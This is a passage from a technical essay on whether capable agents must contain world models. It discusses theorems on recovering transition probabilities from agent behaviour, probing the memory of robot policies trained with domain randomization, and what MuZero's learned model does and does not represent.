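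To recover the probabilities themselves, the outsider offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and a lottery with known odds, and varies those odds. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries per test and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of just 1% raises this limit to 0.15.

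The lotteries also help to explain why immediate goals weren't enough in the 2025 theorem. An agent that compares an event with a lottery reveals the event's probability even if the event is only one step away. The outsider needs a known scale to measure the unknown probability against. Repeated attempts provide one, as does the random device with known odds in Richens and Everitt's theorem about changed environments.

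### What the agent must remember

Nayebi's result about memory is the closest of these theorems to a claim about an agent's internals. Suppose a robot has the same current view of a closed box in two cases. In the first, it has seen someone put a ball inside, and there is an 80% chance that a ball will be there when the box opens. In the second, it has seen someone take a ball out, and the chance is 20%.

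If the robot's memory is also the same in both cases, it must bet the same way in both, and its bet will be wrong in one of them. Its average regret over the two cases is at least 0.375, however it randomizes. If such pairs make up one tenth of an evaluation, confusing them all adds at least 0.0375 to the average regret. A robot with less average regret than that must have different memories for the two cases in at least some of the pairs.

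This resembles Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem, in which an agent had to store different things for any two observations that led to different beliefs. Nayebi's version tolerates mistakes and doesn't require the smallest possible memory. It establishes tracking, but only of distinctions that the tests make important. As in Wentworth's repair, the stored states could be arbitrary labels.

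Nayebi also shows that even a perfect set of transition probabilities isn't enough to answer every question about cause and effect. If two actions each work half the time, for example, you can't tell from the probabilities whether one would have worked on an occasion when the other failed.

### Guarantees for single transitions

The error in the 2025 theorem goes to zero only if the agent keeps its failure rate below some fixed level as goals get deeper. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that no imperfect agent can do this at every depth. They take a goal for which the agent's chance of success is, say, 90% of the best possible, and require the agent to achieve it repeatedly, returning to its starting point each time. After seven repetitions, its chance of success is less than half of the best possible.

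The proof covers only deterministic agents without memory. It also assumes that such an agent pursues each repetition exactly as it would pursue the goal on its own, so the proof doesn't apply to an agent that is better at the long goal than at the short one. A simpler proof for these agents is that they always do the same thing in the same state, so they can never take one action there and later come back and take another. The claim remains unproved for agents with memory, but small errors would probably build up over long goals.

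The 2025 theorem is still valid, since it covers any given depth. But good performance at depth 51 doesn't justify assuming the same failure rate at depth 5,000, which a very accurate model would require.

Lu and colleagues respond by giving up on a guarantee for the whole environment. They test one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success rate depends only on that transition's probability. The agent chooses between getting the transition exactly $r$ times in $N$ attempts and getting it exactly $r+1$ times. If its failure rate on these goals is at most $\delta < 0.5$, the error for that transition is at most

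$$\frac{1}{2(N+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P_{ss'}(a)\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr).$$

For a probability of 0.5, 25 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, this gives 0.055, about half of the 2025 bound. But the second term doesn't shrink with more attempts, so the bound never falls below 0.031. After about 240 attempts, the 2025 bound is tighter. With many attempts, 120 and 121 successes are almost equally likely, so an agent with any tolerance for failure can choose either.

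The method has a more basic limitation, because checking that the agent meets the condition requires the transition's true probability, or a very good estimate of it. Lu and colleagues accept this and present the method as an audit of where an agent's behaviour fits the world. In a maze with 625 states, they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the audit, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. An auditor can therefore use the method to find where an agent is reliable, but not to learn about parts of the world they don't already understand.

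They also prove that behaviour alone can be misleading. If an agent performs badly in the real environment, an outsider can construct a false model in which the same behaviour looks good. Similarly, if an agent performs well by the standards of its own beliefs, the algorithm from Richens and colleagues returns those beliefs, whether or not they are true. An outsider who wants a model of the real world therefore needs separate evidence that the agent performs well there.

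### Does the agent use the model?

A stored threshold is enough, as in Richens and Everitt's theorem. For example, the robot could follow a rule to turn left whenever $k$ is at least 7. If it stored such a threshold for every transition, an outsider could extract the whole model, although the robot itself might be unable to combine two steps into a plan.

Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy contains the information needed to simulate the environment. They agree that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan, or justify deeper claims about what the agent knows. The title in the conference proceedings, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), could suggest that the agents rely on their models. "Contain" is more accurate than "need", but only in the sense that a model can be extracted from the policy.

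The list of stored numbers meets the conditions that the proof uses, but not everything that the theorem assumes. The theorem requires success at every goal up to depth $n$, and Cifuentes notes that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with $n$. No agent could store a separate answer for each goal, so a successful agent must have a compact way to work out the answers. Planning with a model is an obvious way to do this, but nobody has proved that it is the only way.

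Richens and colleagues also argue that a capable agent's activations must encode the world model, because its choices depend on them. This is true of its activations across many goals taken together, but on any one occasion they only have to determine whether the robot turns left or right. A researcher who examined the network while it pursued a single goal might therefore find no transition probabilities.

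The same caution applies to the paper's conclusion that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. In reinforcement learning, a model-free method trains a policy without building an explicit model. The theorem is consistent with such a method producing an agent this capable, but it implies that the agent will have learned the transition probabilities in some form.

### Do the goals contain the answer?

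Another objection is that the theorem's assumptions already contain its conclusion. Each goal in the proof is effectively a question about one transition probability, so it is hardly surprising that an agent that answers all such questions well must have the probabilities. Cifuentes concedes much of this, noting that the goals are independent of the rest of the world and that after the first step the agent can do no better than move at random. Nayebi's bets on future observations are even more plainly questions about probabilities.

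Richens and colleagues reply in part that the goals are simple either-or navigation tasks and that the proof needs only a few of them. They expect many other sets of tasks to work too, and their simplified algorithm already uses a different set. They think general abilities could emerge this way, since an agent that learns a few simple tasks has, in principle, enough information to achieve any goal in the same environment.

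This reply shows that the required goals are simple, but not that ordinary training includes them. The maintenance robot's choice between repairing the machine and finding an engineer reveals only which is more likely to succeed. Suppose the repair takes three steps that each work 90% of the time, so it succeeds 73% of the time. Choosing it over a 70% chance of finding an engineer shows that the product of the three probabilities is at least 70%, but doesn't determine each one. Thousands of varied goals might determine them all, but the theorem doesn't establish how many ordinary goals that would take.

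The goals in the proof are also unusual because the agent must commit itself before it has tried anything. Most real goals would let the robot push the door a few times first. An agent that learned quickly could then do well while knowing very little in advance, as a practising agent could in Richens and Everitt's setting.

### What replaces structural stability

The 2025 theorem assumes success across a family of goals in a fixed environment, where the linear theorem assumed structural stability. Changing the goal rules out success by coincidence, as changing the heater's strength did in the linear theorem. A robot that always turned left would succeed whenever $k$ was high but fail once $k$ was low enough. The agent receives an exact description of each new goal but no new information about the environment, so whatever it needs to know about the door must already be in its policy.

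This choice determines what the model covers. The integrator in the heated room needs no information about the room because it does one job in many different rooms, whereas the agent in the 2025 theorem does many jobs in one environment, so its policy must contain information about how that environment responds to its actions. Because the theorem assumes a fixed environment, it doesn't guarantee how well the agent will perform if the environment changes. If someone oils the door so that it opens 95% of the time, the robot may keep betting as if the figure were 70%.

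Richens and colleagues also show that the two kinds of variety require different knowledge. An agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing whether one feature of the present state causes another, but an agent that adapts to interventions on those features may need to know this. Success at many goals therefore requires an agent to model what its actions lead to, but not necessarily the mechanisms behind those outcomes.

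## Robot policies trained on randomized physics

In the theorems about changed environments and many goals, the agent receives an exact description of each new shift or goal, but a robot usually has to cope with unfamiliar physics without one. Engineers often prepare robots for this with *domain randomization*. They train the policy in a simulator and draw the simulator's physical parameters $\mu$, such as masses, friction and delays, afresh for each episode. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward over these draws:

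$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[R(\pi, \mu)\big]$$

The policy gets sensor readings but not the physics parameters $\mu$. Domain randomization is the closest engineering counterpart to perturbing the plant in Francis and Wonham's theorem, because one controller has to work in many plants without a description of the one it faces. But the changes are large rather than arbitrarily small, and the policy only has to do well on average.

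### One unknown number

A single equation shows when a policy has to work out what it is controlling:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + b\,u(t)$$

The policy has to bring $x$ to zero. It observes $x$ and chooses $u$, but $b$ is unknown and stays fixed for the episode. With the rule $u = -kx$, each step multiplies $x$ by $1 - bk$. The table gives the best fixed $k$ for three ranges of $b$.

| Possible values of $b$ | Best fixed $k$ | Error left after one step, at worst |
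|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.1 to 10 | 0.198 | 98% |
| −1 or +1 | None works | At least 100% |

In the narrow range, the rule $u = -x$ cuts the error to under 1% within three steps, so the policy doesn't need to identify $b$. In the wide range, a fixed rule still works, but it can take about 35 steps to halve the error. It has to push gently in case $b$ is 10, so it is slow even when $b$ is 1. A policy with memory can calculate $b$ from how far $x$ moved after one push, and then remove the whole error with its next push.

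If $b$ can be −1 or +1, any linear rule that shrinks the error for one sign makes it grow for the other. A policy with memory can push once, observe which way $x$ moves, and store the sign of $b$, which takes only one bit.

Strictly speaking, the policy doesn't need internal memory even in this case. Suppose a rule sets $u = -x$ when the size of $x$ is between 1 and 2, $u = +x$ when it is between 2 and 4, and keeps alternating with each doubling or halving. A push in the wrong direction doubles $x$, which moves it into a band where the rule pushes the other way. The rule always reaches zero within two steps because $x$ itself stores the result of the previous push. An ordinary network without memory can't copy this rule exactly, because its output varies continuously with $x$. Its output would be zero at some values of $x$ between the bands, and $x$ would stay there.

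How often each value occurs matters as well as the range. If $b$ were −1 in only 1% of episodes and the reward were 1 for success and 0 for failure, the rule $u = -x$ would earn 99% of the maximum reward, so training would do little to make the policy learn anything about $b$.

Control theorists studied problems like this long before robots learned in simulators. *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (1986) computes the best control law for a constant but unknown $b$. "Dual" means that each action both steers the system and provides information about it. With noisy measurements these purposes can conflict, because a larger push reveals more about $b$ but can also do more damage. Kjellqvist's *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* considers a controller that can measure the size of $x$ but not its sign. The strength of the controller's response is fixed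 in advance, while its direction is "learned, forgotten, and relearned online".

### Early experiments with memory

The best-known robot experiments date from 2017 to 2021 and are still among the most informative about what a policy's memory contains. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target. They randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm (from a quarter to four times the default) and the puck's friction (from 0.1 to 5). They compared a *recurrent* network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, with networks that had little or no memory.

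| Policy | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 91% | 89% |
| Receives the last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% |
| No memory | 83% | 67% |
| No memory, trained without randomization | 51% | 0% |

Randomization clearly mattered, but the evidence that memory did is weaker. The policy without memory still succeeded most of the time, so most of the task didn't require it to identify anything. On the real arm, the recurrent policy succeeded in about 25 of 28 trials and the one without memory in 8 of 12, a difference that could be due to chance.

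OpenAI's robot hand provided stronger evidence. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered hand to turn a block to one target orientation after another. They varied the block's dimensions by up to 5%, the masses of the block and hand by up to 50% and the friction by up to 30%, along with several other parameters. On the real hand, the recurrent policy achieved a median of 13 rotations in a row before it dropped the block or ran out of time. Two memoryless policies achieved medians of 3.5 and 3.

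These medians come from only ten trials each, which the team ran at different times on hardware that kept breaking. When OpenAI's researchers tried the same recurrent policy on their modified hand a year later, its median was 2. The comparison in simulation is more reliable. The recurrent policy was clearly better than the memoryless one with all the randomizations, but without any, the two learned equally fast and ended up equally good. This matches the equation with unknown $b$, where memory helps only if the range is wide enough.

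Robustness required much more training. With full randomization, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience to perform as well as it did after three years without randomization.

### Reading the hand's memory

Andrychowicz and colleagues also found that the network's internal state after five seconds correctly predicted, in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Nobody had trained the policy to record the block's size. Roboticists call this *implicit system identification*, because the policy picks up information about the physics without a separate component that estimates it.

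Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) examined this more closely in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, using *automatic* domain randomization, which starts from a single simulated environment. The algorithm repeatedly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range, then widens the range if the policy does well there and narrows it if the policy does badly. Akkaya and colleagues expected this to produce policies that learn while they run, because a network of limited size can't memorize a separate solution for every environment. Altair similarly proposes ruling out lookup tables by capping the length of a policy's description.

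Small separate networks called *probes* were trained to predict, from the policy's internal state (its memory), whether a parameter was above or below its average. At the start of an episode, the probes did little better than guessing. As the hand manipulated the cube, accuracy for the cube's size rose above 80%, while accuracy for its mass stayed between 50% and 60%.

The memory of the Rubik's cube policy contained less information about mass than that of an earlier policy for handling a plain block. This probably reflects what the tasks require, since the cube policy turned the cube carefully, whereas the block policy tossed the block around. When a probe estimated which of eight equal ranges contained the cube's size, its uncertainty fell from three bits to about two in under five seconds, equivalent to narrowing eight possibilities to four, and then stopped falling. Akkaya and colleagues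 conclude that the policy stores only what it needs, but a probe can miss information, so the memory might contain more.

They also probed policies for the block task after training with increasingly wide randomization.

| Randomization | Training time | Probe accuracy for block size | Median successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.64 days | 68% | 0.5 |
| Medium | 4.37 days | 75% | 2 |
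| Large | 13.76 days | 79% | 11.5 |
| Extra large | Longer, at larger scale | 83% | 12.5 |

This matches the equation's prediction that a wider range makes identification more valuable. But the policies with wider randomization also trained for longer, so we can't use the table to separate the two effects.

### Does the policy use what a probe can read?

A probe establishes tracking by showing that the policy's memory contains the information. To find out whether the policy uses that information, researchers have to change the memory and see whether the policy behaves differently.

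Akkaya and colleagues did this in 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand flipped the Rubik's cube 50 times. Undisturbed, the first flip took between five and six seconds and later ones about four. They then disturbed the system after the 10th and 30th flips in three ways:

- When they erased the policy's memory, the next flip took much longer, and the time then fell again. Hardly any trials failed, perhaps because the cube was already in a good position.
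- When they kept the memory but redrew the physical parameters, flips also slowed down and then recovered. The hand was more likely to fail than after an erasure.
- When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually became rarer. The hand never quite did as well as one whose joint had been broken from the start.

Erasing the memory doesn't change the physics, so the slowdown shows that the policy relies on something in its memory, but not necessarily the cube's size. For example, the policy receives positions but not velocities, so it may also use its memory to track motion, and an erasure removes everything stored there.

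The result of redrawing the physics is more suggestive. If outdated information about the cube is worse than none, the policy must be using it. However, a cube that suddenly changes size or weight in the hand would be easy to drop whatever the policy's memory contained. A cleaner experiment would change only the part of the memory that encodes size and check whether the hand adjusts its grip as if the cube had grown or shrunk.

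*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that keep their memory between episodes of the same task, in mazes and video games. As an agent repeats a task, its memory settles into a stable loop. When the researchers disturbed the memory or the environment, the memory briefly left the loop and then returned to it. Similar behaviours also came with similarly shaped loops. This correlation, like a probe's accuracy, doesn't show that the agent uses what its memory contains.

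Such a loop resembles an internal model in the control sense, but Li and colleagues attribute it to the repeating observations that drive the network. If they are right, the memory is more like Thobani's bicycle spring, which follows the ground because the ground keeps pushing on it, than an oscillator that could continue the pattern on its own.

### Building the identification in

Some robot policies certainly use an estimate of their surroundings, because engineers designed them around one. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot this way in *RMA*, short for rapid motor adaptation. In the first stage of training, one network compresses 17 environmental quantities, such as payload, motor strength and ground friction, into eight numbers. The walking policy receives these numbers, and the two networks learn together. A real robot can't measure the original 17 quantities,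 so in the second stage another network learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of the robot's states and actions.

Kumar and colleagues compared several versions in simulation, with parameters that could go slightly beyond the training ranges and change during an episode.

| What the walking policy receives | Success |
|---|---|
| The true eight-number summary | 76.2% |
| An estimate of the summary (RMA) | 73.5% |
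| No information about the environment | 62.4% |
| An estimate of all 17 quantities | 56.5% |
| The summary, with adaptation switched off | 52.1% |

Switching off the adaptation removed more than 20 percentage points, so the policy uses its estimates. When the real robot stepped onto an oily sheet and began to slip, two of the eight numbers changed, and they stayed changed after it recovered its gait.

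The policy that received estimates of all 17 quantities did worse than the one that received none. Estimating every quantity is difficult, and different combinations can have the same effect on the robot's movement. Kumar and colleagues point out that the eight numbers needn't be physically correct as long as they lead to the right actions. Even those estimates contain errors, so *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) improves a two-legged robot's walking by further training its policy on the imperfect estimates it will receive.

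Some newer robots are also trained directly to store particular information. *SleepWalking* (2026) trains a legged robot without cameras to reconstruct features of the terrain and of its own physics from its history. A probe that reads those features from the robot's memory confirms that this extra training worked, but provides little evidence that a robot trained only to walk would store them too, which a selection theorem would have to show.

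### Cautious policies instead of informed ones

The policy with no information about the environment still succeeded 62.4% of the time, which is the main obstacle to a selection theorem based on domain randomization. Kumar and colleagues describe it as very conservative. It corresponds to the small fixed $k$ in the equation, which works for every $b$ between 0.1 and 10 but is slow for most of them.

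Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, explain the same problem for drones with four rotors. A policy without memory can't tell an agile drone from a sluggish one, so in a dangerous position it has to take the action that would save the sluggish one. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that wide randomization can make a policy conservative even on the robot its designers had in mind. It advises engineers to measure the important parameters as accurately as practical and randomize only around the remaining uncertainty. This is sensible, but narrower ranges also reduce the pressure on a policy to identify those parameters.

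*Symmetry-Guided Memory Augmentation for Efficient Locomotion Learning* (2025) compares policies with and without memory for walking robots with damaged joints. Memoryless policies trained on a wider set of joint failures moved more cautiously, taking shorter steps and touching the ground more often than one trained on a narrower set. Policies with memory trained on the wider set adapted, keeping a more normal stride and compensating for the damaged joint.

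Improved robustness alone is therefore weak evidence of identification. *GzDRL* (2026) trained a drone to balance a pendulum while varying masses, inertias and motor response times by up to 10%. Over 1,000 randomized test episodes, the drone averaged a reward of 643, compared with 440 for a policy trained on fixed values. With such a narrow range, a single cautious rule could have produced the improvement.

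Engineers sometimes widen the randomization to encourage a policy to identify its surroundings. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) slightly increased the ranges so that its humanoid's policy would make better use of a compressed description of its physics. *LocoFormer* (2025) combines extreme randomization with a much longer memory than earlier walking robots had. With the training ranges doubled, its policy kept adapting over several seconds, whereas earlier policies could draw on only a few hundred milliseconds of experience.

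Even training on a wide range of physics isn't enough if the robot never gets the information it needs. *Poke and Strike* (2025) concerns physical properties that a robot can discover only through motions different from those its task requires. Training will favour these exploratory motions only if the benefit of identifying the property outweighs the time and risk involved.

### A few parameters are less than a model of the physics

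A policy that identifies its plant and uses the result still falls far short of having a full world model. In the equation with unknown $b$, a policy that has identified $b$ needs only the rule $u = -x/b$. It doesn't need to predict the next value of $x$ or compare two possible pushes. An engineer who read $b$ from the policy's memory could predict $x$, but only because the engineer already had the equation.

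The memory does contain a copy in the control sense, since both $b$ and its stored value stay constant during an episode. This is the simplest possible copy, with the same dynamics as an integrator at zero error. Unlike the integrator, though, the policy stores information about the plant itself.

The stored information may not even correspond to a parameter that a physicist would name. If $b$ is the strength of a motor divided by the mass it moves, then a heavy machine with a strong motor behaves exactly like a light one with a weak motor when both have the same $b$. The policy cannot distinguish them by how they respond to its actions, and it does not need to. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes this as a general limitation, since different physical conditions can produce indistinguishable histories.

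Eschmann and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of 1,000 simulated drones, then trained a single recurrent network to imitate all of them. The network has only 2,084 parameters, yet it flew ten real drones that weighed between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms, and adapted to each within milliseconds. They expect the network to infer only combinations of physical properties that affect flight, such as the ratio of thrust to weight. Researchers who searched the network for the drone's mass could easily find nothing, even if it had identified everything relevant to flying.

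Some designs require more, such as the hybrid internal model, a walking controller described in *Physical AI*. It estimates the robot's velocity and also learns a representation by training against the next observations. This is closer to modelling dynamics, but the controller's designers chose that training objective, so it isn't an example of performance alone producing a predictive model.

What a policy learns to identify also depends on what varied in training. Andrychowicz and colleagues briefly tried their robot hand on a sphere instead of a block, and the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. They suggest this may be because they hadn't randomized any of the parameters that govern rolling.

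## MuZero and models sufficient for decisions

A drone policy that estimates the ratio of thrust to weight, but not the weight itself, omits something it doesn't need. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is a good case for studying how much more a competent system can omit, because its model of a game doesn't have to predict what the game will look like.

As Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, MuZero has three parts that learn together:

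- The representation function turns recent screens or board positions into a *hidden state*, which is a list of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a *value*, the total reward that MuZero can expect from there on.

To choose a move, MuZero searches through imagined sequences of actions, using 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. Apart from a penalty on large weights, training minimizes

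$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\Big].$$

The three terms in MuZero's training loss compare the reward predicted after $k$ imagined steps with the reward that followed in the real game, the predicted value with an estimate of the real future rewards, and the predicted policy with the one that the search recommended. No term compares the hidden state with a real position, and the hidden state doesn't need to contain enough information to redraw the screen.

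MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without the rules that AlphaZero had been given. It also beat the previous best Atari agent, which had no explicit model, in 42 of 57 games. Of the four meanings of "contains a model", *use* certainly applies to MuZero, because its designers built its search around its model. It is less clear how closely the model resembles the game.

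### Two floors that a model can merge

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise standard for models of this kind. Suppose an agent in state $s$ follows a policy $\pi$ for one step, and a function $v$ gives the worth of each state it could reach. The *Bellman operator* calculates what that step is worth:

$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s) = \mathbb E\big[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\big]$$

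Here $A$ is the action that the policy chooses, $r$ the reward, $S'$ the next state and $\gamma$ a discount on the future. A model has its own version, $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$, based on its own rewards and transition probabilities. The model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, if

$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v = \mathcal T_\pi v \quad\text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal V.$$

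For example, suppose a robot takes a lift that stops at a red floor with probability $p = 0.3$ and at a blue floor otherwise. Each floor is worth 10 points to the robot, whatever it does there. If the ride earns nothing and $\gamma = 0.9$, the ride is worth

$$0.9\,\big(10p + 10(1-p)\big) = 9,$$

whatever $p$ is. A model can therefore have the wrong $p$, or merge the two floors into one, without any loss.

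Now add a second function to $\mathcal V$ that gives the red floor 10 points and the blue floor none. The ride is then worth $9p$ in the model. Its true value is 2.7, so only a model with $p = 0.3$ is correct, and merging the floors no longer works. Adding policies to $\Pi$ also narrows the choice of models. If $\Pi$ contains only the policy of taking the lift, the model can be completely wrong about where the stairs lead.

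Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models can only shrink as the policy set $\Pi$ and the function set $\mathcal V$ grow, and that it always contains the true model. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. A single deterministic policy, even with every possible function, fixes the results of only one action in each state, which leaves 1,520 of these probabilities undetermined. Suppose instead that there are five policies, one for each action, and that each policy takes its action in every state. Combined with 20 functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, these policies rule out every model except the true one.

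### Wrong models that are good enough

An agent with only one reward doesn't need a model that is correct for every possible function. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the model give each policy in $\Pi$ its correct long-run value. Many models can meet this condition even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. In the lift example with two equally good floors, no policy's value depends on $p$, so adding policies to $\Pi$ would never reveal it.

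A model that gives every policy its correct value is provably good enough for planning, because a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. It can assign any behaviour to features that never affect value, like the background of an image. One such model of a four-room maze contained many diagonal moves that were impossible in the real maze, but its errors balanced out, so every policy still had the correct value.

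So practice at one goal, however varied, doesn't force a model to be accurate about everything. The extra functions in the 2020 result amount to other goals the agent might have. This fits the finding that an outsider can recover the full transition probabilities from an agent that succeeds at enough different goals.

MuZero has a weaker guarantee than these models. Grimm and colleagues show that minimizing a simplified version of its loss also limits the model's error about long-run value, but only for MuZero's current policy. The guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for every deterministic policy. If the only optimal policy is left out, the model may undervalue it, and a planner using the model will then choose a worse one. When they also trained MuZero's model on the values of its past policies, its median score across the 57 Atari games improved slightly.

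### Leaving out chance

A model can also omit randomness. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that a deterministic model can be value equivalent over a single step even in a random environment. When only the red floor is worth 10 points, the model could predict that the lift always leads to a hidden state worth 3 points, which is the correct average even though the state matches no real floor.

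MuZero's original model is deterministic. If it were random, its loss would favour the wrong answer. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the value of a floor sampled from the model and the value of the floor the lift reaches. A model with the correct 30% chance has an average loss of 42, because its samples often differ from what happens, while a model that always predicts a value of 3 has an average loss of 21. Voelcker and colleagues show that this bias affects a family of similar losses. When the loss is used only to train the model, subtracting an estimate of the model's variance corrects the bias.

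The proof for deterministic models covers only one step, and leaving chance out of the model can cause problems when planning over several. If a robot should turn left on a red floor and right on a blue one, a planner that predicts a single averaged floor can't plan for both. In the paper's experiments, stochastic models improved performance in some environments.

### What MuZero's model contains

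*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how close MuZero comes to value equivalence. It compared the rewards MuZero's model predicted with the rewards the same actions earned in the real game. Predictions over a step or two were nearly exact, but errors grew with every further step, even within the number of steps that training covered and even for the policy that had generated the training data.

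The model was less accurate at evaluating behaviour unlike MuZero's own. Jinke He and colleagues ranked every possible action sequence of a fixed length by how likely MuZero was to choose it. In Cart Pole, for example, where the agent balances a pole by moving a cart left or right, they ranked all 256 sequences of eight actions. In all three games, the less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error in evaluating it. In two of the games, models from early in training also had large errors when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agent learned later.

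These errors limit what MuZero can find by searching. Its search normally concentrates on actions to which the learned policy gives high probability. He et al. removed this guidance to see whether the model could support a search without it. In all these tests, they also replaced MuZero's value estimates with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend more on the model itself.

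| Game | Agents trained | Steps predicted in training | Search without the policy's guidance | Guided search compared with the policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 30 | 10 | Works to some extent | Better, with enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | 30 | 10 | Fails completely | Better, with enough simulations |
| Breakout | 20 | 5 | Fails completely | No better |

The policy therefore keeps the search where the model is accurate. This may also explain why the model looked much better in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to ten seconds per move, compared with about 0.1 seconds in training, and its search scaled as well as AlphaZero's search, which used the real rules. But the policy still guided MuZero's search, so the result is weak evidence about the model's accuracy on moves that MuZero would hardly ever consider.

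De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) found in *Visualizing MuZero Models* that the hidden states MuZero predicts for a sequence of actions can diverge from those it computes from real observations after the same actions. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since different hidden states can give the same values, but they warn that it could make planning unstable.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (*Demystifying MuZero Planning*, 2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network trained to reconstruct the board or screen from the hidden state. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the reconstructions were accurate for a few imagined steps and blurry after 20. In Atari games, they became much worse beyond the five steps that training covered. Training the decoder alongside MuZero pushed the hidden states to retain visual detail, so an ordinary MuZero probably retains less.

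The hidden state may contain information about an object even when the decoder doesn't draw it. In Breakout, where the player has to keep hitting a ball with a paddle, the decoder failed to draw the ball. Yet this MuZero averaged 359 points, which would be very hard without information about where the ball was. The ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out added little to the decoder's error.

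Gomoku gives a clearer example of something the model omits. Guei and colleagues found that MuZero's imagined games included stones placed on occupied points and moves made after someone had won. In one game, White completed a row of five after Black had, and the predicted value still favoured Black. On average, the values stayed accurate for about ten imagined steps past the end of the game. The model doesn't need to represent the rule that the game stops, as long as its predicted values still reflect who won.

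MuZero can play well with such a model partly because it starts a new search from the real position before every move, so the errors of one search don't carry over to the next. Averaging also helps. In Go, the model overestimated some positions and underestimated others, so averaging partly cancelled out the errors. But searches of several thousand simulations made MuZero play worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

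### How much one reward reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an outsider learns about an environment from the best policy for a single reward. The environment has $n$ states and $m$ actions. The outsider knows the reward but nothing about the transition probabilities, and so treats every possible set of them as equally likely. For any reward that isn't the same in every state, the answer is exactly

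$$n \log_2 m \ \text{ bits}.$$

The proof uses symmetry to show that every deterministic policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. For any two policies, swapping the results of their chosen actions wherever they differ turns an environment where one is optimal into an environment where the other is. There are $m^n$ policies, since each of the $n$ states allows $m$ choices, and exact ties have measure zero. Learning which policy is optimal therefore rules out all but $1/m^n$ of the environments.

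With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy carries about 46 bits, or one bit for every 41 unknown probabilities in the environment. The gap widens in larger environments. With 1,000 states and 5 actions, the policy carries about 2,300 bits, while the environment has nearly five million unknown probabilities.

A list of $n$ choices among $m$ actions can't hold more than $n \log_2 m$ bits, so an optimal policy carries as much information as its format allows, and a more complicated reward wouldn't increase it. An outsider who already knew something about the environment, such as that the action labelled "left" usually moves the agent left, could learn no more than this from the policy. In the smaller environment, the optimal policy for each further reward adds at most another 46 bits, so recovering all 1,900 probabilities accurately would require optimal policies for many different rewards.

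The result covers only policies that are deterministic, have no memory and are exactly optimal. It also measures only what can be inferred from an agent's choices, and the agent may contain much more. MuZero's networks, for example, predict rewards and values as well as choosing moves. But assuming only that an agent succeeds at one reward provides very little information about what the agent contains.

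### Models of useful actions

A competent agent may also need to model only some of its actions. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *affordance* for an action that has its intended result in a given state. For example, picking up a block is an affordance for a robot hand next to the block, but not for one across the room.

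They adapt the theorem about agents with many goals, but compare the agent only with the best agent that has the same affordances. An outsider can then recover the transition probabilities for those actions. Let $d$ be the goal depth, $\zeta$ the regret allowed on each task and $\delta$ the chance that the agent exceeds it. For any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\Pr\big(\text{error} \ge \phi + \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{\rho^{\,d\varepsilon}}{1-\rho}, \qquad \phi = \frac12\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{d(1-\zeta)}}, \qquad \rho = 2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

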